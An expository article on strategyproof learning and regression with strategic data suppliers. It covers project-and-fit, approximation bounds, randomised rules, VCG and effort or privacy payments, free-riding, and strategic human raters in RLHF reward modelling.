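Dekel and colleagues noticed that a supplier in this position gains by reporting labels that agree with the supplier's own favourite model. (A's false reports are 20, 20 and 20, and A's favourite forecast is 20.) Payments can remove the motive to do this, but they also wanted a rule that works without them. Their answer, "project-and-fit", makes the change on every supplier's behalf:

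1. Use LAD to find the model that best fits each supplier's own labels.
2. Replace the supplier's labels with that model's predictions.
3. Apply LAD to all the replaced labels together.

In the example, the nine labels become three 20s, three 9s and three 18s, and the forecast is 18. Manager A gets the same forecast that the lie would have produced under LAD, so A has no reason to lie. A would still like a higher forecast, but the rule already counts all of A's stores as 20, and reporting higher numbers wouldn't move the median. B can't lower the forecast either.

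When the analyst fits a constant, a supplier's total error grows as the forecast moves away from the supplier's own median in either direction. So the supplier again has a single favourite forecast, and step 3 is a median vote in which each supplier has one vote for each of its data points.

When a supplier has an even number of points, several forecasts can be equally good for it. A manager whose two stores could sell 10 and 20 jackets has the same total error at every forecast from 10 to 20. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, prove that the rule is always strategyproof for constants, but they prove group strategyproofness only when every supplier has an odd number of points. Dekel and colleagues claim group strategyproofness without that condition, which can't be right. Suppose the tie-break counts the manager with stores at 10 and 20 as 10, a second manager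 has two stores at 20, and a third has two at 10. The forecast is 10. If the first manager reports 20 and 20, the forecast rises to 20. The first manager's total error stays the same, and the second manager's falls to zero.

### Where the factor of 3 comes from

These results measure accuracy by total absolute error instead of squared error. With one point per supplier, LAD has an approximation ratio of 1 on this measure, because it minimises that total. Project-and-fit has a ratio of 3. In the nine-store example it does much better, with a total error of 45 against a minimum of 39.

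The proof for constants works by counting labels. Let $a$ be the forecast and $a^*$ the best one, and suppose $a$ is too low by $D$. Since $a$ is the median of the replaced labels, at least half of them are at or below $a$. Each of those belongs to a supplier whose own median is at or below $a$, so at least half of that supplier's true labels are also at or below $a$. Therefore, at least a quarter of all $N$ true labels are at or below $a$.

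Let $C$ be the total distance from $a$ to the labels at or below it, plus the total distance from $a^*$ to the labels above $a^*$. The forecast $a$ adds at most $D$ to this for each label above $a$, and $a^*$ adds $D$ for each label at or below $a$. So

$$\text{error at } a \le C + \tfrac34 ND, \qquad \text{error at } a^* \ge C + \tfrac14 ND,$$

and the ratio can't exceed 3.

Project-and-fit's total error can get close to three times the minimum. Suppose 101 managers have 101 stores each. Each of 51 managers has 51 stores that could sell 20 jackets and 50 that could sell 10. All the other managers' stores could sell 10. Project-and-fit returns 20, although only 2,601 of the 10,201 stores could sell that many, and the total error is 2.9 times the minimum. In the same way, a party can win an election with little more than a quarter of the votes if it narrowly wins just over half of the districts.

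Dekel and colleagues prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 3, even with two suppliers. Their proof gives both suppliers the same odd number of points, with all of one supplier's labels at $y$ and all of the other's at $y'$.

1. Start with the labels 1 apart. A rule with a finite ratio must return a forecast between them, so it is within $1/2$ of one of them, say $y$. Now move the other supplier's labels further away, doubling the gap. If this brought the forecast closer to $y'$, a supplier whose true labels were $y'$ would report the more distant ones. So the forecast either stays within $1/2$ of $y$ or jumps to within $1/2$ of the other supplier's new labels. Repeating this makes the gap as large as we like, with the forecast always close to one supplier's labels.

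2. Suppose it ends up close to $y$. Change that supplier's labels so that just over half are $y$ and the rest are $y'$. The supplier's favourite forecast is still $y$. The actual forecast can't move, because the supplier would then have a reason to lie either before or after the change.

3. Now about three-quarters of all labels are at $y'$, while the forecast is still close to $y$. Its error is about three times the minimum.

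### What a lottery adds

An analyst can also pick one supplier at random and return the model that best fits that supplier's labels. No supplier gains by lying, because their labels affect the result only if they are picked, and honest labels then give them the model they most prefer.

If $n$ suppliers have equally many points and all label the same features, the expected error is at most $3 - 2/n$ times the minimum, for any class of models. Let $C_i(f)$ be supplier $i$'s average error under model $f$, let $f_i$ be $i$'s favourite model and $f^*$ the best one overall. The average distance between the predictions of $f_i$ and $f^*$ is at most

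$$C_i(f_i) + C_i(f^*) \le 2\,C_i(f^*) .$$

Choosing $f_i$ instead of $f^*$ therefore adds at most $2C_i(f^*)$ to each other supplier's average error, and adds nothing to $i$'s. Averaging over the draw gives a ratio of $1 + 2(n-1)/n$. With two suppliers the ratio is 2, compared with 3 for the best deterministic rule, but it approaches 3 as the number of suppliers grows. When the rule fits only constant functions, the features don't matter, so the suppliers needn't share them.

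Better lotteries exist when only two predictions are possible. Balkanski and Zhu describe one, from work by Meir and colleagues on classification. If a share $P$ of the suppliers prefers the prediction 1 to the prediction 0, the rule returns 1 with probability

$$\frac{P^2}{P^2 + (1-P)^2} .$$

The rule's ratio is 2 however many suppliers there are, and no randomised strategyproof rule does better. Because of the squares, the rule is unlikely to return the value a small minority prefers. If one supplier in ten prefers 1, the rule returns it about 1% of the time, whereas picking a supplier at random would return it 10% of the time.

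### Lines through the origin, and other lines

Project-and-fit works equally well for a line that must pass through the origin, $\hat y = \beta x$. The absolute error at a data point is

$$|\beta x - y| = |x|\,\left|\beta - \frac{y}{x}\right| ,$$

so a point with feature $x$ and label $y$ acts like a vote for the slope $y/x$, with weight $|x|$. Fitting the slope is then the same problem as fitting a constant, and the factor of 3 carries over.

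Project-and-fit can be manipulated when the line has an intercept. Dekel and colleagues give one supplier the points $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$ and the other $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$. A line can pass through any two points with different features, so replacing each supplier's labels with its own best fit changes nothing, and project-and-fit gives the same fit as LAD here. It returns $y = x/4$, which misses the second supplier's labels by 0.75 and 0.5. If that supplier reports 1 instead of 0 at $x = 2$, the fit becomes the flat line $y = 1$. The supplier's errors on its true labels are then 0 and 1, so its total error falls from 1.25 to 1.

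With two coefficients, the value a supplier prefers for one depends on the value of the other. Take a supplier with a label of 0 at $x = 1$. If the slope is $-1$, the supplier prefers an intercept of 1 to one of 2. If the slope is $-2$, the preference reverses. The analyst therefore can't hold a separate median vote on each coefficient. The economists Border and Jordan showed in 1983 that useful strategyproof rules exist when people's preferences about each coordinate don't depend on the other coordinates. When they relaxed that condition slightly, the only rules left were dictatorships, in which one person's favourite always wins.

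Dekel and colleagues conjecture that the same holds for regression with two or more coefficients and at least three points per supplier. They consider rules that can return every model, which any rule with a finite ratio must be able to do.

A dictatorship has no accuracy guarantee. Suppose one supplier has labels of 0 at $x = 0$ and $x = \varepsilon$, and the other has labels of 1 at $x = 1$ and $x = 1 + \varepsilon$. The line $y = x$ has an average error of $\varepsilon/2$. Choosing alone, each supplier would pick the flat line that fits its own two labels exactly, $y = 0$ for the first and $y = 1$ for the second. Both lines have an average error of $1/2$ over all four points, so picking a dictator at random doesn't help here. The guarantee of $3 - 2/n$ doesn't apply because the two suppliers label different features.

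If the conjecture is true, this case differs sharply from the one where each supplier controls a single point. In that case, the weighted LAD of Huang and colleagues is strategyproof and has a finite ratio for any number of coefficients.

### When the data are only a sample

So far each supplier has cared only about the points in the dataset. A person who scores web pages for a search company probably cares about many more pages than the company asks about. Dekel and colleagues represent each supplier's interests as a probability distribution over the features. The analyst draws $m$ points from each supplier's distribution and asks that supplier to label them.

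Balkanski and Zhu point out that no rule that uses only the sampled data can be exactly strategyproof here. A rater might want a score of 0 for nearly every page, but the sample might happen to include only pages that deserve a 1. Honest labels would then misrepresent what the rater wants overall.

But with enough points, a supplier can gain little by lying. Suppose that for every model, a supplier's average error on the sample is within $\varepsilon/2$ of their average error over the whole distribution. A lie can't reduce their error on the sample, because the rule is strategyproof there, so it can reduce their error over the distribution by at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$. Dekel and colleagues assume that people won't lie for a gain this small.

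For this to hold for all $n$ suppliers with probability $1-\delta$, the number of points per supplier must grow in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the errors are bounded and the class of models isn't too flexible. Halving the possible gain thus takes four times as many labels, while adding suppliers makes little difference to how many each must provide. The average error of project-and-fit over the whole distribution is then at most 3 times the minimum plus $2\varepsilon$. Dekel and colleagues print $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$, but the calculation in Balkanski and Zhu's version of the theorem gives the larger figure.

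### Adding an outside guess

A warehouse usually has a rough guess at demand before the managers report. Balkanski and Zhu show how to use this guess without giving anyone a reason to lie. Their rule replaces each supplier's labels as in project-and-fit, adds copies of the guess to the data, and takes the median. The copies work like the phantoms in Moulin's generalised medians, so the rule remains strategyproof.

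The analyst chooses a number $g$ between 0 and 2, lower if they trust the guess more, and adds $(2-g)/(2+g)$ copies of the guess per data point. If the guess is the best constant, the total absolute error is at most $1+g$ times the minimum. However wrong the guess is, the error is at most $1+4/g$ times the minimum.

| $g$ | Copies per data point | Factor if the guess is right | Factor if it is arbitrarily wrong |
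|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 41 |

With $g = 1$, the analyst adds one copy for every three data points, so the dataset grows from $N$ to $4N/3$ entries. At least half of these entries, $2N/3$, must lie either at the forecast or on the far side of it from the best constant.

If the guess is right but the forecast differs from it, none of these $2N/3$ entries are copies, so all of them are replaced labels. At least half as many true labels, $N/3$, lie on the same side. The error is largest relative to the minimum when the other $2N/3$ true labels all equal the best constant, which gives a factor of 2. If the guess is wrong, up to $N/3$ of the entries may be copies, leaving as few as $N/3$ replaced labels. This guarantees only $N/6$ true labels on that side, so the factor can reach $\tfrac56 \div \tfrac16 = 5$.

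In the nine-store example, the analyst adds three copies of the guess. Suppose the rule takes the lower forecast in a tie. A correct guess of 12 lowers the forecast from 18 to 12, the best possible. A guess of 0 lowers it to 9, giving a total error of 48, 23% above the minimum.

An inexact guess can still help. Let $\eta$ be the distance between the guess and the best constant, divided by the smallest possible average error. Balkanski and Zhu prove that the factor is at most $1 + g + \eta$, or $1 + 4/g$ if that is smaller. In the example, the smallest average error is 4.3, so for $g = 1$ a guess that is off by 2 raises the bound from 2 to about 2.5.

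For constants, this trade-off is the best that a deterministic strategyproof rule can achieve. Balkanski and Zhu prove this for forecasts with a high upper limit, and the case $g = 1$ illustrates the proof. Suppose the guess is 0 and slightly more than a third of the suppliers have only labels of 0. For the other suppliers, just over half of the labels are a large number $T$ and the rest are 0.

About two-thirds of all labels are then 0, so the guess is right, and a rule with a factor of 2 can't return $T$. Balkanski and Zhu raise the high labels from 1 to $T$ in small steps and show that strategyproofness keeps the forecast below 1 throughout. If almost half of the first group's labels and all of the second group's are then changed to $T$, every supplier's favourite forecast stays the same, so the forecast must stay below 1. But five-sixths of the labels are now $T$, so the error is about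 five times the minimum.

The same factors apply to lines through the origin. When only two predictions are possible, Balkanski and Zhu's randomised rule can improve on them. Its factor is $1+g$ when the guess is right and $1+1/g$ when it is wrong, for $g$ up to 1, so an analyst who wants a factor of 1.5 for a right guess risks a factor of 3 instead of 9.

All this assumes that the guess doesn't depend on what the suppliers report. If the warehouse bases its guess on the same managers' requests from earlier weeks, a manager may have a reason to inflate those.

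### People who rate a language model's answers

Developers often train language models on human feedback. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and fit a reward model that predicts these choices. They then train the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. Each rater supplies many comparisons, and a rater with strong views may want to influence how the language model behaves.

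Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a version of this with a linear reward model. A response $a$ has known features $\phi(a)$, and rater $i$ values it at $\theta_i^\top \phi(a)$, where $\theta_i$ lists the rater's private weights. The rater prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_i^\top(\phi(a) - \phi(b))}} .$$

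Estimating the weights is therefore a logistic regression on the differences between the responses' features. A dishonest rater answers as if they had different weights. The developer wants the responses with the highest average reward across the $k$ raters.

Adding up the estimated rewards gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose one rater cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Response $a$ has ½ of each feature, while $b$ has ¾ of the first and none of the second. With honest ratings, $a$ wins with a total of 1 to ¾, although the first rater prefers $b$. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature, with weights of $(1,-1)$, the total for $a$ falls to ½ and $b$ wins.

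A single rater can do far more damage than this. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example with 11 raters, ten give a weight of 1 to accuracy, one gives a weight of 1 to politeness, and none cares about length. One response scores 0.99 for accuracy and zero for politeness and length. The other scores zero for accuracy, 0.1 for politeness and 0.995 for length. If the rater who cares about politeness claims to care only about length, with a weight of 10, the second response wins on total reported reward by 9.95 to 9.9, and the total true reward drops from 9.9 to 0.1.

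The example works only if one rater can claim ten times as much weight as each of the others. A developer could prevent that by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but this wouldn't remove the incentive to lie. In the example with two raters, the first rater's lie still works after scaling, by 0.53 to 0.5.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. If voters may rank three or more options in any order, and each option can win, the only deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. A dictatorship does badly when every rater has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, but they all share a second choice worth almost 1 and value everything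 else at almost nothing. The shared second choice then has an average reward of nearly 1, while the dictator's favourite has an average of about $1/k$, which is 1% with 100 raters.

To avoid this result, they assume that the language model can adjust each feature's average level independently of the others, within fixed limits. The best policy then sets a feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. This removes the difficulty that Dekel and colleagues had with slopes and intercepts, because what a rater wants for one feature no longer depends on the others.

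Pessimistic Median of MLEs resembles project-and-fit. It estimates one set of weights, with a margin of error, from each rater's comparisons, and then takes the median of each weight across raters. Finally, it picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward within those margins of error. If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof, because the raters would in effect take a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad, and exaggeration wouldn't change anyone's vote.

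When the weights are estimated, an error can flip a sign, so a rater may gain a little by lying. For $d$ weights and $n$ comparisons per rater, the gain is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gain also depends on how varied the comparisons are. If a rater never sees two responses that differ in politeness, the developer can't tell how much that rater values politeness.

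The loss in average reward, again ignoring logarithms, is supposed to be at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. That term grows with the number of raters. To keep it constant while doubling $k$, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater, and eight times as many in total.

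The first term is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean, and to shrink to zero as the number of raters grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive it from a lemma that assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which isn't enough. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of $-0.1$ and 40% give it a weight of 1. The median is $-0.1$ and the mean is 0.34, regardless of the number of raters. The method would minimise a feature that the developer should maximise. The guarantee needs a further condition, such as weights distributed symmetrically around their mean.

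A real language model also probably couldn't adjust every feature independently. For example, a response can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave restricted policies and nonlinear reward models to future work, and their March 2025 paper has no experiments with raters or language models.

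## What if suppliers care about privacy, effort or payment?

In the settings above, suppliers care about the model's predictions, and the analyst can influence suppliers only through the choice of learning rule. An analyst who can also pay or charge suppliers can keep OLS and still make honest reporting their best choice. Payments can also motivate people who have no stake in the predictions but dislike the work of collecting data or the loss of privacy. Without payments, if suppliers benefit only from having a good model, each contributes less as their number grows, and a large dataset may be hardly more accurate than a small one.

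### Charging suppliers for the harm they cause

Dekel and colleagues apply the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, a standard method in economics for making people bear the costs they impose on others. The analyst fits the model by OLS and charges each supplier for the squared error that their data add to everyone else's predictions:

$$\text{charge}_i = \sum_{j\neq i}(\tilde y_j-\hat y_j)^2 \;-\; \min_\beta \sum_{j\neq i}(\tilde y_j - x_j^\top\beta)^2 .$$

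The first sum is the others' error under the fitted model, and the second is the lowest error they could have had without supplier $i$. Supplier $i$ can't influence the second sum. Apart from that constant, supplier $i$'s total loss is the squared error on their own true label plus the squared error on the others' reports. OLS minimises this total if supplier $i$ reports the truth, so no other report can lower it, whatever the others report.

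Suppose the three stores could sell 10, 12 and 20 jackets, and each unit of squared error costs a store one euro. If all three managers report honestly, the forecast is 14. The third manager then loses 36 euros from the error and pays a charge of 18 euros, for a total of 54 euros. Reporting 38 would raise the forecast to 20 and remove that manager's error, but the charge would rise to 162 euros.

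With honest reports, the charge works out as

$$r_i^2\,\frac{H_{ii}}{1-H_{ii}},$$

so suppliers pay most if they have high leverage and are far from the line. The three managers pay 8, 2 and 18 euros. The analyst can also give each supplier any sum that doesn't depend on that supplier's own report, such as a flat fee for taking part.

Unlike strategyproof rules without payments, VCG doesn't sacrifice accuracy, since the fitted model has the smallest possible error. It also works for any loss function and for suppliers with several data points, where LAD fails.

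The scheme is hard to use, though. Dekel and colleagues point out that it can be infeasible to pay users or collect money from them, especially on the internet, and that coalitions can manipulate the scheme. Suppose two managers could each sell 20 jackets and a third could sell 10. If everyone is honest, the forecast is 16.7, and each of the first two loses 16.7 euros from the error and the charge together. If both report 25, the forecast is 20 and each loses only 12.5 euros, because each manager's lie makes the other's lie appear less harmful.

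The analyst must also know what an error costs a supplier in money. If the manager in the first example minded errors twice as much as the analyst assumed, the manager's best report would be 24.5 instead of 20.

### Paying for effort

Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, consider suppliers who don't care about the model. The analyst asks each supplier to estimate the label at a given point. If supplier $i$ spends effort $e$, measured in money, the estimate is right on average and has variance $\sigma_i(e)^2$. More effort lowers the variance, with diminishing returns. The analyst knows $\sigma_i$ but can't observe the effort or the true value.

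The analyst therefore compares the report with $\hat y_{(i)}$, the prediction for that point from a model fitted to everyone else's data, and pays

$$a_i - b_i\,(\tilde y_i - \hat y_{(i)})^2 .$$

The gap between the report and the prediction has two sources, the supplier's own error and the error in the others' prediction. These errors are independent and average zero, so their variances simply add. If $V_i$ is the variance of the others' prediction, the supplier's expected payment minus effort is

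$$a_i - b_i\left(\sigma_i(e)^2 + V_i\right) - e .$$

The supplier's effort doesn't affect $V_i$. The supplier therefore works until one more euro of effort lowers the expected penalty by exactly one euro:

$$-\,b_i\,\frac{d\,\sigma_i(e)^2}{de} = 1 .$$

To obtain a particular effort from supplier $i$, the analyst substitutes that effort into this equation and solves for $b_i$. The supplier's best effort is the same whatever the others do, because their effort changes only $V_i$.

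Suppose five people estimate the same number by averaging repeated measurements. Each measurement costs one euro and has a variance of 1, so $e$ measurements have a variance of $1/e$. The equation becomes $b_i = e^2$, and an analyst who wants four measurements from each person sets $b_i = 16$. The expected penalty is then $16 \times (1/4 + 1/16) = 5$ euros. With $a_i = 9$, each person expects to receive 4 euros, which just covers the cost of four measurements.

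The analyst therefore gets the same result as if they could order people to make four measurements and reimburse them exactly, and no voluntary scheme can be cheaper. Cai and colleagues prove that this holds for OLS, polynomial regression and several other methods, provided the model can still be fitted without one supplier's data.

The guarantee applies to expected payments, so a person who does everything right can still end up owing money. In the example, this happens about 18% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. The decision to take part also depends on the others' effort. If the other four people make only one measurement each, making four is still a person's best choice, but they expect to receive only 1 euro for it.

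Suppliers in this model choose their effort and then report whatever they find. They could do better if they could also choose what to report. All five could agree to report 10 without measuring anything, and each would receive 9 euros. Even a supplier acting alone may want to adjust an unusual result towards what they expect the others to find.

Finding the best set of points to ask about is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, but the payments work just as well with an approximate solution. If the points are fixed and the analyst only has to decide who estimates which, a standard matching algorithm quickly finds the best assignment for OLS.

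*Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (2017) extends payments of this form to several buyers who use the same suppliers. Each supplier then responds to the sum of the buyers' penalty rates, and the supplier's effort is the same in every equilibrium among the buyers.

### Paying people who value their privacy

*Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2015) studies people who would rather not reveal their label, such as their answer to a survey question about their habits.

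They first solve the problem without privacy concerns, using a payment that removes the motive to adjust an unusual label. The analyst and the suppliers share a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the coefficients before seeing any data. From a supplier's report, the analyst calculates $q_i$, the prediction that someone with this label should expect from the others' data. The payment is

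$$a - b\left(\hat y_{(i)} - 2\hat y_{(i)}q_i + q_i^2\right) = a - b\,(q_i-\hat y_{(i)})^2 - b\,\hat y_{(i)}\left(1-\hat y_{(i)}\right),$$

and the supplier can't influence the last term.

Suppose there are no features and everybody expected an average of about 15 beforehand. A supplier with a label of 21 might reasonably expect the others' average to be 18, halfway between 15 and 21. Under the payment for effort, this supplier would do best to report 18. Here the analyst makes that adjustment instead, turning a report of 21 into 18, so the supplier earns the highest expected payment by reporting the true label.

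The argument requires $\hat y_{(i)}$ to be right on average, which holds for OLS if the other suppliers are honest. Truth-telling is therefore only a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, whereas under VCG it is the best choice whatever the others do. Without privacy costs, the incentive can be tiny, and Cummings and colleagues show that total payments can shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

Privacy costs complicate this. The standard measure of privacy loss is differential privacy. A procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, which is a change of about 1% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If this condition applied to everything the analyst produces, a person's own payment could hardly depend on their report, so the analyst could not reward honesty. Cummings and colleagues therefore apply it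 only to what other people can see, which is the published model and the others' payments. They assume that person $i$'s privacy cost is at most $c_i\varepsilon^2$, where $c_i$ varies between people.

OLS can't satisfy the condition, because there is no general limit on how far one person's data can move the fit. Ridge regression can satisfy it once the analyst adds noise. The procedure has five steps.

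1. Collect the reports and divide the suppliers into two groups at random.
2. Fit a ridge regression with penalty $\gamma$ to all the data, and one to each group.
3. Add random noise to the coefficients of all three fits. The size of the noise is proportional to $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$, so a larger penalty needs less noise.
4. Publish the noisy model fitted to all the data.
5. Pay each supplier by the formula above, using the other group's noisy model to calculate $\hat y_{(i)}$.

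The penalty makes truth-telling only approximately optimal because it biases the predictions. A supplier who wants to match them has a reason to shift their report in proportion to this bias. If $\gamma$ grows more slowly than $n$, the bias disappears as the data accumulate.

In the equilibrium, everyone whose $c_i$ is below a threshold reports honestly and can gain only a small amount by lying. Those above the threshold may report anything, since the payment may not make up for their loss of privacy.

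How fast the results improve depends on how common extreme privacy concerns are. Cummings and colleagues assume that the share of people with $c_i$ above $\tau$ is at most $\tau^{-t}$ for some $t > 1$. The analyst can then choose any $\delta$ between 0 and $t/(2+2t)$, and with high probability, up to constant factors:

| Quantity | Upper bound as $n$ grows |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the coefficients | $n^{-\delta}$ |
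| Share of suppliers who may lie | $n^{-\delta}$ |
| Most that an honest supplier could gain by lying | $n^{-3/2+\delta}$ |
| Total payments | $n^{-1/2+\delta}$ |

(Their general accuracy theorem, as printed, gives only $n^{-\delta/2}$ for the squared error. Bounding the effects of the lies, the noise and the penalty separately and then adding their squares gives the faster rate.)

Protecting privacy this way makes learning much slower. If $t = 2$, $\delta$ must be below 1/3. With $\delta = 0.3$, increasing the number of suppliers a hundredfold reduces the bound on the squared error by a factor of 4, whereas with OLS and honest data it would reduce the error itself by a factor of about 100.

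The total bill shrinks as more people take part because each person's data matter less in a larger dataset. The analyst can therefore lower $\varepsilon$ quickly, and privacy costs fall with the square of $\varepsilon$. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that the total wouldn't tend to zero if dealing with each person had some fixed cost.

The gain from lying and the average payment both shrink at the rate $n^{-3/2+\delta}$, so the theorem doesn't show that the gain becomes small compared with the payment. With a million suppliers and $\delta = 0.3$, both are of the order of a ten-millionth of the unit used for costs. At that scale, people's habits and their trust in the analyst would probably matter more than the payment.

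### More features than suppliers

A medical study may record thousands of features for a few hundred patients. OLS has no unique solution for such data, and the noise that Cummings and colleagues add would overwhelm the result. *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression* (Zhu, Manseur and colleagues, 2024) adapts the scheme to this case, assuming that only a few coefficients differ from zero.

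OLS needs only two summaries of the data, a table of how the features vary together and a list of how each feature varies with the label. Zhu and colleagues limit extreme values in the data and add noise to these summaries instead of to the coefficients. They then set small entries in the table to zero, which makes it invertible if most pairs of features are nearly unrelated. Finally, they calculate the coefficients, move each one towards zero by a fixed amount and drop those that reach it. Each supplier's payment again depends on how their report compares with a model fitted to the other half of the suppliers.

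They set $\varepsilon = n^{-\xi}$, where $\xi$ can be any value between 1/3 and 1/2. Ignoring logarithms, the squared error is then at most proportional to $n^{2\xi-1}$ and total payments to $n^{1-3\xi}$, so a larger $\xi$ reduces payments but increases the error. As $n$ grows, a $\xi$ near 1/3 makes the error fall almost as fast as $n^{-1/3}$ but hardly reduces payments, while a $\xi$ near 1/2 makes payments fall almost as fast as $n^{-1/2}$ but hardly reduces the error. The number of features affects the error only through its logarithm.

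These results require stronger assumptions about people. All but a share $n^{-3\xi}$ of the suppliers must be honest, and since $\xi$ exceeds 1/3, that allows fewer than one dishonest supplier on average in a large dataset. The scheme can require this because Zhu and colleagues assume that extreme privacy concerns are exponentially rare. They also assume that a privacy loss costs a supplier at most about $c_i\varepsilon^3$. If the cost fell only with $\varepsilon^2$, as in the earlier work, payments to cover it would total about $n^{1-2\xi}$, which grows with the number of suppliers.

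### Sharing the benefit without payments

Patients in a medical study may want it to succeed because they could benefit from the treatment. They might then provide data without being paid, but each would prefer the others to bear most of the burden.

Ioannidis and Loiseau (2013), in *Linear Regression as a Non-Cooperative Game*, model this as a choice of precision. Supplier $i$ adds random noise to their label, or measures it less carefully, and tells the analyst how noisy the result is. The precision $\lambda_i$ is 1 divided by the variance of the reported label. The analyst fits the model by generalised least squares, which minimises the sum of squared residuals weighted by precision. Each supplier then chooses $\lambda_i$ to minimise

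$$c_i(\lambda_i) + F\!\left(\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j x_j x_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\right).$$

The first term is the supplier's private cost of precision. The second, which is the same for everyone, measures the uncertainty of the fitted coefficients, for instance by summing their variances.

Like the earlier game with averages, this one has a potential function. The function has only one minimum at which the analyst can fit the model, so there is one useful equilibrium. There are also useless equilibria, such as when the model is a line and nobody provides any data. No one then has a reason to start, because a single point can't determine a line. A few non-strategic suppliers are enough to rule this out.

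The free-riding is easy to calculate for $n$ identical suppliers, a single coefficient and a private cost of $c\lambda^p$. The variance of the estimate is 1 divided by the total precision, $n\lambda$. Each supplier stops when a little more precision would cost them as much as it would benefit them:

$$p\,c\,\lambda^{p-1} = \frac{1}{(n\lambda)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda \propto n^{-2/(p+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{n\lambda} \propto n^{-(p-1)/(p+1)} .$$

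| Private cost of precision | Each supplier's precision | Variance of the estimate | Suppliers needed to halve the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ($p=1$) | $n^{-1}$ | Constant | No number is enough |
| Quadratic ($p=2$) | $n^{-2/3}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Cubic ($p=3$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many |
| Precision fixed, no free-riding | Constant | $n^{-1}$ | Twice as many |

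With linear costs, adding suppliers doesn't increase total precision. If each unit of precision costs 0.01, the total precision is 10 and the variance 0.1, whether there are ten suppliers or a thousand. Linear costs can easily arise when suppliers average repeated measurements that each cost the same, because precision is then proportional to the number of measurements.

Roussillon and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Degradation of Linear Regression Estimates With Strategic Data Sources*, prove the general result for regression with any number of coefficients. Suppliers know their own features but only the distribution of everyone else's. If multiplying the coefficients' variances by $s$ multiplies the uncertainty term by $s^q$, then with identical suppliers this term falls at the rate

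$$n^{-q(p-1)/(p+q)}$$

instead of the usual $n^{-q}$. Adding up the variances corresponds to $q = 1$, which gives the rates in the table.

If suppliers' costs differ, the slowest possible rate is set by the smallest exponent. For example, if the exponents range from 2 to 3 and $q = 1$, the uncertainty falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/3}$ and no faster than $n^{-5/9}$. Roussillon and colleagues don't know how much of the gap between these bounds comes from their method of proof.

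Who contributes also depends on how the cost grows with precision. With linear costs, only suppliers with the most informative features contribute. For a straight line fitted to features spread evenly around zero, these would be the suppliers at the two ends. With costs such as $\lambda^2$, the first bit of precision adds almost no cost, so everyone contributes something.

Free-riding hurts the suppliers as well as the analyst. Ioannidis and Loiseau compare the suppliers' total cost at the useful equilibrium with the lowest total they could achieve together. The ratio is at most $n^{1/(p+1)}$ when the uncertainty is the sum of the variances, and $n^{2/(p+2)}$ when it is the sum of the squared entries of the coefficients' covariance matrix. In the linear example with 100 suppliers, the first bound is 10 and the actual ratio is about 5. Roussillon and colleagues prove a bound of $n^{q/(p+q)}$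 for their version of the game and show that some cases come arbitrarily close to it.

### Is generalised least squares still the best rule?

When the precisions are fixed, a classical theorem by Aitken shows that generalised least squares has the smallest variance of all rules that are linear in the reports and right on average. Ioannidis and Loiseau claimed that this remains true when suppliers choose their precision. Gast and colleagues (2020) extend that work in *Linear Regression from Strategic Data Sources* and show that the claim is false, because a rule that gives less precise estimates from the same data may encourage suppliers to provide better data.

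A small example shows how. Two suppliers report on a single number. Supplier A's cost is $0.81\lambda$, and supplier B's is $\lambda^3/3$.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Precision of A | Precision of B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised least squares | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Weights fixed in advance | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

Supplier A responds more strongly to a change in weight, so shifting weight from B to A gains more precision from A than it loses from B. But the analyst must commit to these weights. Switching to generalised least squares once the reports arrive would lower the variance further, to 0.76, but if suppliers expect the switch, they return to their original choices.

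Gast and colleagues also show that generalised least squares remains optimal if all the suppliers' costs are powers of $\lambda$ with the same exponent, even if those costs are higher for some suppliers than for others. In other cases, they prove under mild conditions that any improvement over generalised least squares is limited by a factor that depends on how much the cost functions differ. Roussillon and colleagues add that this factor doesn't grow with $n$, so choosing better weights can't improve the slow rates in the table above.

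### What must the analyst know?

The schemes differ most in the information they require.

| Scheme | What the analyst must know | What suppliers must know or believe |
|---|---|---|
| VCG charges | What an error costs each supplier in money | Nothing about the others |
| Payments for effort | How each supplier's effort affects their accuracy | The others' accuracy, but only to decide whether to take part |
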